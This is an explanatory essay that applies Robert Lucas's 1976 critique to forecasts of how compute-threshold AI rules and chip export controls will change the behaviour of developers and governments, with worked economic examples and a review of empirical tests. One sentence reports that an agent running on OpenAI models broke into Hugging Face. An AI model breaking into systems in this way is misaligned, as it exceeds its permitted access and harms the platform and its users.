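# The Lucas critique and forecasting the effects of AI policy

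## What a forecast of a policy's effects has to predict

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in people's past behaviour may break when the government changes the rules, because people take the new rules into account when they decide what to do. This argument is called the Lucas critique. Lucas was writing about macroeconomic policy, but the same problem arises whenever someone uses past behaviour to predict the results of a new law, and AI policy now depends on many such predictions. The European Union and some American states attach legal duties to AI models above a certain size, and the United States restricts the sale of the chips that developers use to train them. The effects of these rules depend on how companies and other governments behave once the rules apply.

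Suppose a legislator is considering a reporting duty for every large AI model and asks how many models it will cover. An analyst counts the existing models above the proposed size and answers 24. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives that figure for the end of 2024, counting models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the threshold at which the EU's strictest model rules begin. The figure is fine as a description of the past, but it leaves out models that developers have not trained yet, which will be most of the models the duty covers. It also leaves out how developers might respond to the duty, such as by training a slightly smaller model or not offering the large one in that country, and it doesn't account for the agency in charge, which may later change the threshold.

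Even the number of existing models above that size is uncertain. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified 33 and listed 22 more that it believed were smaller but could not rule out. Many developers do not disclose how they trained their models, so Epoch AI often infers a model's size from its test scores. When it tested this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

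The US government has produced an estimate much like the analyst's. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require companies to report every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. BIS put the number of companies over these limits at "between zero and 15" at the time of publication. It expected the number to grow as the technology advanced, but noted that the Commerce Secretary would update the limits, which might hold it down. BIS did not model how companies might react to the rule, though the filing requirements gave them a reason to. A company would have had to notify BIS once it planned such a run within the next six months, and then file for seven more quarters even if it had nothing new to report.

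The omission did little harm to BIS's immediate purpose, which was to show that the rule would spare small businesses. The reactions of large technology companies would not lead small businesses to own giant clusters. The omission would matter much more to a legislator who wanted to know how many models companies would report to the government. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, so there is no outcome to compare the estimate with.

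An obvious repair is to forecast the number of models. Kumar and Manning start from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divide this training share among models of different sizes in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for models trained with more than 10^25 operations is 45 by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. If they are right, the answer of 24 will be too low by a factor of three within two years.

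This is a large improvement, but it fixes only one of the omissions. Kumar and Manning tested their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. The method's proportions came from those same years, however, so the test was easy. More importantly, no developer in those years had any obligations under the EU's threshold, so the test supports the forecast only if developers keep behaving as they did before the threshold existed. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the rules could make releasing large models less attractive, which would make their figures too high, but they do not estimate by how much.

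Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a more elaborate projection with the same gap. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The scenarios differ in how much companies invest in the largest training run, how many models they release each year and how many of those come close to the largest in size. A law could change all three, but Epoch AI varied them for other reasons, such as disappointing technical progress or an investment boom, so the range between scenarios doesn't account for a law's effects.

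### Three different forecasts

People who ask what a policy will do may want any of three kinds of forecast. An *unconditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen, without assuming that governments adopt any particular policy. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a particular policy. An *effect forecast* is a forecast of the difference between the world with the policy and the same world without it.

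Invented numbers make the relation clear. Suppose that without a new rule developers would release 60 models above some size next year. With the rule they would release 48, because they would shrink eight models to fit under the line and cancel four. Suppose also that the rule has an even chance of passing. Write N₁ for the expected number with the rule, N₀ for the expected number without it, and p for the probability that it passes. Then:

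- the unconditional forecast is p × N₁ + (1 − p) × N₀ = 54;
- the conditional forecast is N₁ = 48;
- the effect forecast is N₁ − N₀ = −12.

An analyst who assumes that developers will carry on as before puts 60 in both places and gets an effect of zero. Her assumption guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence that the rule leaves the number of large models unchanged.

Only the effect forecast evaluates the policy. After a rule takes effect, accidents may fall when they would have fallen anyway, or rise when they would have risen faster without it. The other two kinds of forecast cannot be used to tell whether the rule made a difference, even when they are accurate. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2026 runs from 51 to 119 models. A true count of 57, twenty below their median, would fall within that interval whether the EU's rules had discouraged twenty models or computing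 power had grown more slowly than they expected.

The arithmetic above also assumes that the rule's passage is not evidence of anything else about the world. Usually it is, because legislatures often act after something has gone wrong, and that event changes behaviour too. A forecaster who compares "accidents if the rule passes" with "accidents if it fails" is then measuring the effects of that event along with those of the rule.

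The EU is a current example of this confusion, although the timing there was accidental. The European Commission gained the power to fine AI developers only days after news broke that an agent running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices in response to recent incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Some of those changes would probably have come without any law, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute them all to the law.

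A forecast of a policy's effects compares what people do under the policy with what they would do without it, and only one of these can ever be observed. A legislator has to decide before the policy is adopted, so the unobserved part is how developers, chip companies and governments will behave under rules they have not yet faced. Data on their past behaviour can help predict this, but it doesn't include their behaviour under the new rules.

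### Terms

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Lawyers also need a convention for which operations count. The BIS proposal counted later fine-tuning as part of training, along with the first large run, while Epoch AI does not list fine-tuned versions of a model separately.

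A *decision rule* is the way an actor's choice depends on its circumstances and expectations. For example, a developer might train the largest model whose expected revenue covers the cost of the chips. This rule can produce different choices as chips get cheaper. It may also stop describing the developer's behavior once a law adds a cost that the rule doesn't include.

A *policy regime* is the set of rules, and expectations about future rules, under which people make decisions. In the EU, the regime for developers of general-purpose models changed while their duties stayed the same. Their obligations applied from August 2025, but as Soares notes, the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from August 2026. Developers knew both dates in advance, and some may have adjusted early. A forecaster who assumes behaviour changes on the day a law takes effect can miss this.

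A *reduced-form relation* is a statistical relation between observed quantities that does not separate the decisions producing it. Kumar and Manning rely on one such relation, in which models ten times larger received between about 8 and 12.6 times as much computing power in total from 2017 to 2023. Choices about revenue, investors, chip supply and rivalry produced this pattern, and a forecaster can extend it by a few years without separating them. But if a law changes one of those choices, the relation does not show how the pattern will change. Extending it anyway involves a *fixed-behaviour assumption*, which is that a decision rule seen before a policy will stay the same after it.

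### Who decides, and under which rules

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). It sorts the possible targets of such laws into seven stages, from chip designers through cloud companies and model developers to end users. Three groups of actors matter most for rules on the largest models and the chips they depend on.

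Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta decide how large a model to train, when to release it and in which countries. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, decide which chips to design and where to sell them, and buyers decide which to order and where to install them. States also respond to one another's measures and revise their own. These are the main rules facing these groups at the end of 2026.

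| Rule | What brings an actor under it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or designation by the Commission | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
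| US chip export controls | Selling advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to China and certain other destinations | Since October 2022, with several revisions |

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the two American ones, so it covers many more models. Kumar and Manning report that in April 2025 about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and only two exceeded 10^26. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has extra duties under EU law but none under the Californian law.

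The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not fully determine which models fall under the rule. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, explains that above the threshold the Act only presumes systemic risk, roughly the capacity to do harm on a large scale. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, can challenge a decision that its model poses such a risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds. Providers of models in this class must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their number at 5 to 15 companies worldwide. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of those models have lighter duties, which concern documentation, copyright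 and a public summary of the training data.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request can incur one (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, Uuk reports, the signatories of an open letter were still urging EU leaders to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.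 They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures. Almost all the evidence on how developers behave under the Act therefore comes from before fines were possible or soon after.

Parts of the Act are still changing. An amending package has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. These rules concern how AI is used, not model size.

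The American laws also start from a size threshold. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their largest models and to report serious safety incidents, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A forecaster therefore has to consider how developers will behave near both the size and revenue thresholds. For export controls, BIS looks mainly at a chip's technical performance and destination, and requires the seller to obtain a licence. But much of the intended effect is on buyers abroad, whom American law may not reach.

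Governments can also change a policy while analysts are forecasting its effects. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. They published their forecast in late April, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

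## Lucas's argument of 1976

In the early 1970s, economists who advised governments on taxes or inflation usually worked with large econometric models. These are sets of equations whose numbers come from past data. One equation might relate household spending to income, and another might relate business investment to taxes. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) describes all such models with a single expression:

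y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output, employment and prices. The term x(t) stands for outside influences, including those the government controls, such as tax rates, and ε(t) for random shocks. Theta (θ) is a list of numbers that describe behaviour, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. F is the form of the equations, which the economist chooses in advance.

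To evaluate a policy, an economist estimated θ from past data and then wrote down a future path for x, such as a tax rate two points lower for the next five years. She ran the model on that path and compared the result with those for other paths. She could use any path without saying why the government would choose it or whether anyone expected it. But she had to assume that θ would be the same on every path, which is a fixed-behaviour assumption about a whole economy.

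Lucas summed up his objection as a syllogism. The equations of an econometric model consist of the decision rules of people and firms, who choose what is best for them. The best rule changes systematically when the things they have to predict, such as future taxes or prices, start to behave differently. So a change in policy will systematically change the equations. For example, a firm may buy new machines whenever its profits are high, because in its experience high profits last for several years. If a new tax makes high profits short-lived, the firm will lose money by following this rule and will probably drop it. An economist who estimated the rule before the tax would then forecast purchases that the firm doesn't make.

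The conclusion is a little broader than the premises allow, since a policy that doesn't affect anyone's decisions wouldn't change the equations. It also doesn't establish how much the equations would change, and the change might be too small to matter. Lucas therefore used examples to show that the resulting errors could be large.

He also proposed a replacement, in which the government follows a rule:

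x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The numbers in λ (lambda) describe the policy rule, such as how far the government cuts taxes when unemployment rises by a percentage point, and η(t) stands for random departures from the rule. A change of policy is now a change in λ. It changes the path of x, as in the old method, but also the behaviour θ, because θ depends on λ. The economist must therefore find out how θ varies with λ. Since λ has only one value in data from a single policy regime, she needs either data from several regimes or a theory of how people decide.

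### What people expect

A theory of this kind has to include what people expect under each policy rule. Lucas took his account of expectations from Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), which proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Muth called such expectations rational. He argued that if a theory predicted prices much better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could profit by speculating or by selling forecasts to the firms. Those opportunities would disappear once the firms' expectations, taken together, matched the theory.

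In Muth's theory, individual firms can be wrong and can disagree, as long as their errors do not mostly point the same way. They also don't have to solve equations. He cited studies in which the average expectation in an industry was as accurate as elaborate systems of equations. He also noted that economists often need to predict how expectations will change when the economic system changes, which they can't do with a formula that only extrapolates from past prices. According to the history-of-economics site HET, Muth's paper attracted little notice until Lucas and a co-author took up the idea about a decade later.

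Household spending shows how rational expectations lead to the critique. Suppose a household spends 90% of its expected long-run income, which it estimates from a weighted average of its income in recent years. An economist who relates its spending to its past income will get a close fit. Now the government announces that it will permanently pay the household an extra $1,000 a year. The household immediately raises its spending by $900 because it knows the money will continue. The economist's equation predicts a smaller rise at first and approaches $900 only after several years, because past jumps in income were often temporary. Lucas showed that this error fades if the payment is constant but persists if the payment grows by a fixed percentage every year.

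### The investment tax credit

Lucas's second example, the investment tax credit, gives a better sense of how large the errors can be. The credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had published estimates in 1967 of how such tax policies affect investment, and Lucas considered their work the best of its kind. But they assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. Governments often introduce a credit to fight a recession, and in that case they want firms to regard it as temporary, so that firms hurry to buy machines while it lasts.

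In this example, a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%, both invented figures. The cost of capital r, 14% a year, and depreciation δ, 15% a year, are Lucas's. A firm that buys the machine today will have 85% of a machine in a year, worth what the same amount of new machinery then costs after any credit. The cost of having the machine for a year is the purchase price plus 14%, minus the value of the remainder.

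Without any credit, this cost is $114 − $85 = $29. With a permanent credit, the firm pays $90, but the remainder is also worth 10% less, because buyers next year will get the credit on new machines too. The cost is then $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit lasts for this year only, the firm pays $90 and the remainder keeps its full value of $85, so the cost is $102.60 − $85 = $17.60. The saving is $11.40, about four times as large as with the permanent credit.

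Lucas's own ratios are higher because he considered an economy in which firms have learned that the credit comes and goes. In such an economy a firm also has a reason to avoid buying in years without the credit, since a credit next year would reduce the value of a machine bought today. Write q for the chance that a credit is introduced next year if there is none now, and p for the chance that an existing credit continues. The difference in cost between a year without the credit and a year with it, per dollar of credit, is then

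1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

If firms almost never expect a credit but regard it as permanent once it arrives, q is near 0 and p is near 1, and the expression reduces to r + δ. Hall and Jorgenson implicitly assumed this case. If a credit is frequent but always brief, q is near 1 and p is near 0, and the expression becomes 2 + r − δ. The ratio of the second result to the first is (2 + r − δ)/(r + δ) = 1.99/0.29, or about 7. Lucas thought it more realistic to assume that the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, which makes q one fifth and p zero. The ratio is then 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5.

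| What firms expect | Cost in a year with the credit | Cost in a year without it | Difference | Ratio to the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credit comes as a surprise and is permanent | $26.10 | $29.00 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $17.60 | $30.70 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On every other year | $17.60 | $37.50 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of machinery firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost, so the last column also gives the ratio of the effects on investment. His model includes a tax on profits, which the table omits because it does not affect the ratios. An economist who treated the five-years-off credit as permanent would underestimate the jump in investment by a factor of 4.5.

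Much of that jump is investment that firms would otherwise have made in other years. In the second row of the table, the average cost over the six years is about $28.52, only 48 cents less than with no credit. That is a sixth of the saving from a permanent credit, just as the credit is available in a sixth of the years. A government that wants firms to invest during a recession would get much more investment from the temporary credit than the permanent estimate suggests. But if it wants firms to own more machines in the long run, the temporary credit would do much less than the permanent one.

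Lucas pointed out that the ratios also depend on the length of the period. He assumed that firms buy all the machines they want within one year. If the period is six months instead, r and δ are about half as large and the ratio of 7 becomes almost 14. If firms adjusted gradually, the ratio would probably be somewhat lower. Lucas offered these figures only as orders of magnitude, and they come from a model with assumed probabilities, not from measurements of what firms did. They still show that two economists who agree on every cost could disagree severalfold about a policy's effect if they disagree about how long firms expect it to last.

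### The Phillips curve

The most famous example concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Many economists inferred that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls this inference a classic example of the fallacy. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that permanently higher inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. Economists tested that claim by running the big econometric models, which consistently showed a lasting trade-off. Lucas set out to show that such tests could not settle the question.

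He imagined many separate markets in which each seller sees the price of her own product but not the general level of prices. When her price rises, she has to guess the reason. If demand for her product has risen relative to others, it pays to produce more. If all prices are rising together, it doesn't. She divides the unexpected part of the rise between the two explanations according to how much each kind of price has varied in the past. Write τ² for the variance of prices in single markets around the general level, and σ² for the variance of the general level around what people expected. The share she attributes to her own market is w = τ²/(σ² + τ²). If she produces β percent more for each percent by which she thinks her relative price has risen, then adding up all the markets gives

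output above trend = w × β × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The following numbers are invented. Let β be 1 and let the two variances be equal, so that w is one half. Inflation has averaged 2% for many years, and everyone expects 2%. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend, and in years when inflation is zero, output is 1% below. An economist who plots these years finds a stable line:

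output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

According to this line, inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above trend. Suppose the government acts on this and raises average inflation to 6%. Output may rise by 2% at first, while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, the difference between actual and expected inflation averages zero, and so does the gain in output. The old equation will still predict output 2% above trend every year. If the economist refits it to the new data, she will find the same slope of 0.5, but the constant will have moved from −1 to −3.

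The slope can change too. Suppose the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² triples. Then w falls from one half to one quarter, because sellers who have seen the general price level vary more attribute more of any price rise to general inflation. A percentage point of surprise inflation now raises output by a quarter of a percent, half as much as before.

Economists had tried to allow for slow adjustment by including past inflation in the equation and adding up the coefficients to get a long-run effect. Lucas showed that this doesn't help. Suppose that 60% of each year's inflation carries over into the next year and that people know this. With the numbers above, the fitted coefficients are 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. They add up to 0.2, so an economist would conclude that each extra point of permanent inflation permanently raises output by 0.2%.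 But the true long-run effect in this model is zero, so a positive sum in real data is not evidence of a lasting trade-off.

Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that the model is too narrow because it has only one good and lets output depart from trend only when sellers misjudge the general price level. Glasner suggests that with several goods, higher output in one market could raise demand in others, so average output might depend on inflation. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the model to show that inflation never has lasting effects on output, since one example cannot prove a general proposition. It weakens the critique less, because one example is enough to show that a stable fitted line may fail when policy changes.

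### What Lucas granted to the forecasters

Lucas called the econometric models' short-term forecasting record a success and expected it to improve. But he thought the forecasters owed this success partly to habits that contradicted their own theory. If the models' parameters, θ, were really fixed, more data would always help, yet forecasters rarely used the available figures from 1929 to 1946. They also re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation's predictions had been too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant by the average error.

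These habits make sense if θ drifts over time. Lucas borrowed a model from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a small random step each period. If a period is a quarter and a typical step is one unit, θ will typically have moved one unit after a quarter and ten units after 25 years, or 100 quarters, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A forecaster who keeps correcting her equations can therefore forecast the next quarter well even if the same equations are useless for comparing policies over decades. Lucas thought part of the drift came from people adapting to changes in the economy and in policy, and some from other sources, such as new technology.

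A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. This applies to Kumar and Manning's test, which covered the years before the EU's compute threshold.

Lucas also rejected using the old models only for the first few quarters after a policy change, on the assumption that behaviour changes slowly. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households know that their long-run income has hardly changed, so from the start they cut their spending by less than they usually would after a tax rise. Where behaviour does change slowly, a short forecast leaves out adverse effects that arrive later. The Phillips curves of the time had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but they did not predict that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would then worsen.

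### Announced rules and one-off decisions

Lucas thought that economists could forecast how people would respond to a policy rule if the government discussed it openly and people understood it. The forecaster could then work out what people would expect and, from that, what they would do. If the government instead made a series of decisions that followed no announced pattern, people would learn about the new policy only gradually, and much of it would look to them like noise. Their behaviour might still change, but a forecaster would have no systematic way to predict how.

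This argument requires the forecaster and the people affected to have roughly the same view of what the government will do, but it does not require people to see through every policy at once. Lucas allowed that an official with a free hand might do better than any fixed rule, but he thought nobody could establish this from data. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence."

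This limits what Lucas could say about actual policies, including his own example. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962. To improve on their estimates, an economist would have to know what rule firms believed the government was following when it introduced the credit. Firms had no earlier credits to judge by, and Lucas wrote that this novelty made the rule difficult, or perhaps impossible, to infer. His own estimate of 4.5 doesn't apply to 1962 because it is for a credit that firms have already seen come and go.

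A new policy is therefore hard to forecast by either method, because data from before the policy reflect the old rules and people have not yet had time to form settled expectations about the new ones. Compute thresholds for AI models are new in this sense. Developers knew in advance when the European Commission could start to fine them, but no past cases showed how strictly it would use that power. The short-lived American AI Diffusion Framework was closer to a one-off decision. A chip buyer who expected the framework to last would have prepared very differently from one who expected a reversal.

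Even when a government announces a new rule, people have just seen it abandon the old one, and they may doubt that the new one will last. Lucas's function θ(λ) describes behaviour after people have accepted λ as the rule. It doesn't describe how they behave while they are still deciding whether it will last, and for a new law this could take up much of the period a legislator cares about.

### Earlier versions of the argument

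Lucas said his paper contained little that was new. He traced its ideas to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Friedman's 1957 book on household spending, and Muth. He added in a note that some founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, pointing in particular to Jan Tinbergen and a 1953 essay by Jacob Marschak on measurement for policy and prediction.

Marschak's essay appeared in a volume from the Cowles Commission, a research group that did much to create modern econometrics. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the group with the concepts of structural and policy-invariant parameters. In his account, a relation is invariant to a policy if the policy does not enter the relation directly. Suppose that drivers buy the same amount of petrol at a given price whether a tax or an oil shortage raised it. The relation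 between price and purchases is then invariant to the tax, so an economist can use data from past shortages to predict the tax's effect. Lucas's examples show how a policy can enter a relation through expectations. If drivers think that the tax is permanent and the shortage is temporary, they may respond to the tax by buying smaller cars, and data from past shortages will no longer predict its effect well.

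The general idea is older still. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explains it with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. This is enough to drive at a chosen speed on that road, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and the relation may fail if any part of the engine changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they still describe some parts of the car when other parts change.

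He took the term from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who used it in a memorandum for a 1938 conference in Cambridge on Tinbergen's early statistical work for the League of Nations. The memorandum was still listed as unpublished when Hendry and Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, included it in a collection with Tinbergen's reply.

Autonomy in Haavelmo's sense is a matter of degree. He imagined all the forms that an economy might realistically take and asked in what share of them a given relation would hold. The larger the share, the more autonomous the relation. Combining several relations into one never increases autonomy and usually reduces it, because the combined relation depends on all of its parts. Kumar and Manning's relation between model size and computing power is one such combination. Haavelmo gave no formula for finding autonomous relations. He thought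 it took factual knowledge and intuition, and called it an art.

He also distinguished a relation's autonomy from how long it lasts. The pedal and the speed may keep the same relation for years if nobody touches the engine, and an economic relation with little autonomy may last just as long if nothing it depends on changes. An adviser considering a particular policy therefore has to judge whether it will change one of those things, and by how much. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas had attacked, pressed Lucas on this point. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) shows that they disagreed with one another about methods and policy but all doubted that the critique mattered much in practice. Economists later tested that doubt against data.

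## When behaviour before a policy is still a usable guide

To test Lucas's argument, an economist needs a clear change of policy and plenty of data from before and after it. She fits the same equation to both periods and checks whether its coefficients differ by more than chance would explain.

Most of the tests use the change in American monetary policy around 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The economist John Taylor estimated that from 1960 to 1979 the bank raised its interest rate by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, and that from 1987 to 1997 it raised the rate by about 1.5 points. If people noticed such a large change, they should have expected different inflation and interest rates afterwards, and the equations for inflation and output should have changed too.

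Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested two kinds of model on quarterly data from 1966 to 1997. In backward-looking models, the kind Lucas had criticised, inflation and output depend on their own past values and on past interest rates. In forward-looking models, inflation and output depend on what people expect them to be next quarter. Economists developed forward-looking models partly so that they would still hold after a change of policy, and derived the equations from assumptions about how households and firms choose what is best for them.

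The table gives some of their p-values. A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the coefficients had not changed. The three dates mark Volcker's change of policy, the bank's return to its earlier operating methods, and Alan Greenspan's appointment as chairman.

| Model | One change, in 1979 | Changes in 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 |
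| Forward-looking | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Forward-looking, with shocks that persist | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

Both forward-looking models changed significantly at the usual 5% level, but the backward-looking model did not. The backward-looking equations also accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output around its trend, while the forward-looking ones accounted for almost none.

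This result supports the backward-looking model less strongly than it seems to. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date, instead of testing the dates they already knew, the backward-looking model also failed, with a p-value of about 0.02 and a break in 1983. They concluded only that it was somewhat more stable than its rivals. They also warned that a model that has remained stable through past policy changes may not remain stable through an unprecedented one.

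### Why a test can miss a change

Before Estrella and Fuhrer, Ericsson and Irons (1995) had also found little sign of the problem. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, they collected all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper, and found virtually no evidence in them that the critique held for actual data. They also tested the demand for money in the United Kingdom for *super exogeneity*. In this test, the economist first shows that the variables people respond to, such as interest rates, have started to behave differently, then checks whether the equation for people's responses has stayed the same. If it has, changes in expectations do not seem to have mattered much for that equation.

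Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, replied that this test cannot detect a change in behaviour in samples as small as those economists usually have. He tried the test on data from an artificial economy, where he knew whether behaviour had changed and could check whether the test was right. A result of "no change" may therefore mean only that the sample was too small.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, doubted that Lindé's artificial economy was realistic enough and built another from estimates of the US economy. People in it look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so Lucas's argument applies by construction. Rudebusch simulated 30 years under one rule and 30 under another, fitted backward-looking equations to the results, and tested whether the equations changed when the rule did. He did this 5,000 times for each combination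 of rules and assumptions. In the median case, the test found a change in only 6% of the runs, close to the false-alarm rate of about 5% expected if nothing had changed.

The coefficients did change, but not by much. In Rudebusch's model, a one-percentage-point rise in the real interest rate lowers output by only about 0.09% in the next quarter. If interest rates have so little effect on people's decisions, a new rule for setting them will have little effect too. When he raised the figure to 0.2%, the test found a change in up to 45% of the runs. He concluded that the old equations could be roughly stable across past policy changes and still be unsuitable for judging a policy outside that experience.

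Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, disagreed with Rudebusch about the 1970s. If a central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation rises, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, and people's belief that inflation will rise can cause it to rise. Rudebusch ruled this out by strengthening the bank's early response in his simulations, because it would have made his artificial economy unstable. Lubik and Surico left the early response weak, and in their simulations a measure of how far inflation persists from quarter to quarter fell from 0.69 to 0.29 when the bank adopted the stronger rule.

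They also found that the usual test wrongly assumes the equations' errors are the same size before and after a policy change. In their simulations, the errors in inflation and output fell by more than half. The usual test detected a change in the inflation equation in only 9% of the runs, while a version that allowed for the smaller errors detected one in 45%. When they applied a corrected test to American data from 1960 to 2005, they found breaks between 1980 and 1983 in all three equations, including those for inflation and output. The usual test had found none when the date of the break was not specified in advance.

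The dates fit Lucas's argument, but they do not prove that the new policy caused the breaks, because the American economy changed in other ways around 1980. Even the corrected test missed more than half of the changes in the simulated inflation equation. An analyst with a few years of data on developers or chip buyers should therefore give little weight to a test that finds no change in their behaviour.

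Longer records contain larger changes of policy. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found large shifts in the equations for wages when inflation began to behave differently. The two main shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s. These policy changes were much bigger than a central bank's decision to respond more strongly to inflation, so it makes sense that their effect was easier to see.

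### The dispute over the 1970s

Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent thought the 1970s had already provided the decisive test. In 1979 they called the forecasts of the late-1960s Keynesian models "econometric failure on a grand scale." They wrote that the models had predicted unemployment of 4% if inflation stayed at 4%. Inflation instead reached 12% at the end of 1974, and unemployment reached 9% a month later.

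*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Keynesians answered Lucas. Most accepted that policy could change people's behaviour but doubted that this explained the combination of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Economists such as Alan Blinder put much more weight on the jumps in oil and food prices. An oil shock can make a forecast badly wrong even if everyone keeps the same decision rules, because the forecaster did not foresee the price rise.

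A large forecasting error on its own is poor evidence for the critique. An economist first has to put the actual oil prices into the old equations and see how much of the error remains. Some of the remainder may come from changed expectations or from other things the model omits.

The Keynesians also disliked Lucas's remedy. Franco Modigliani, who had helped build the Federal Reserve's main model, didn't object in principle to modelling people's responses to policy. But he didn't believe that most people knew what the money supply was or what it did, so he saw no reason to assume they would respond correctly to news about it. He thought they would respond much more to news of a tax cut. Lawrence Klein, another leading Keynesian, wanted economists to study how people actually form expectations.

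### Models of expectations can fail too

Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a model that includes expectations may still misdescribe what people want and what limits their choices, or how they form expectations. In either case, the parameters it treats as fixed may change when policy changes.

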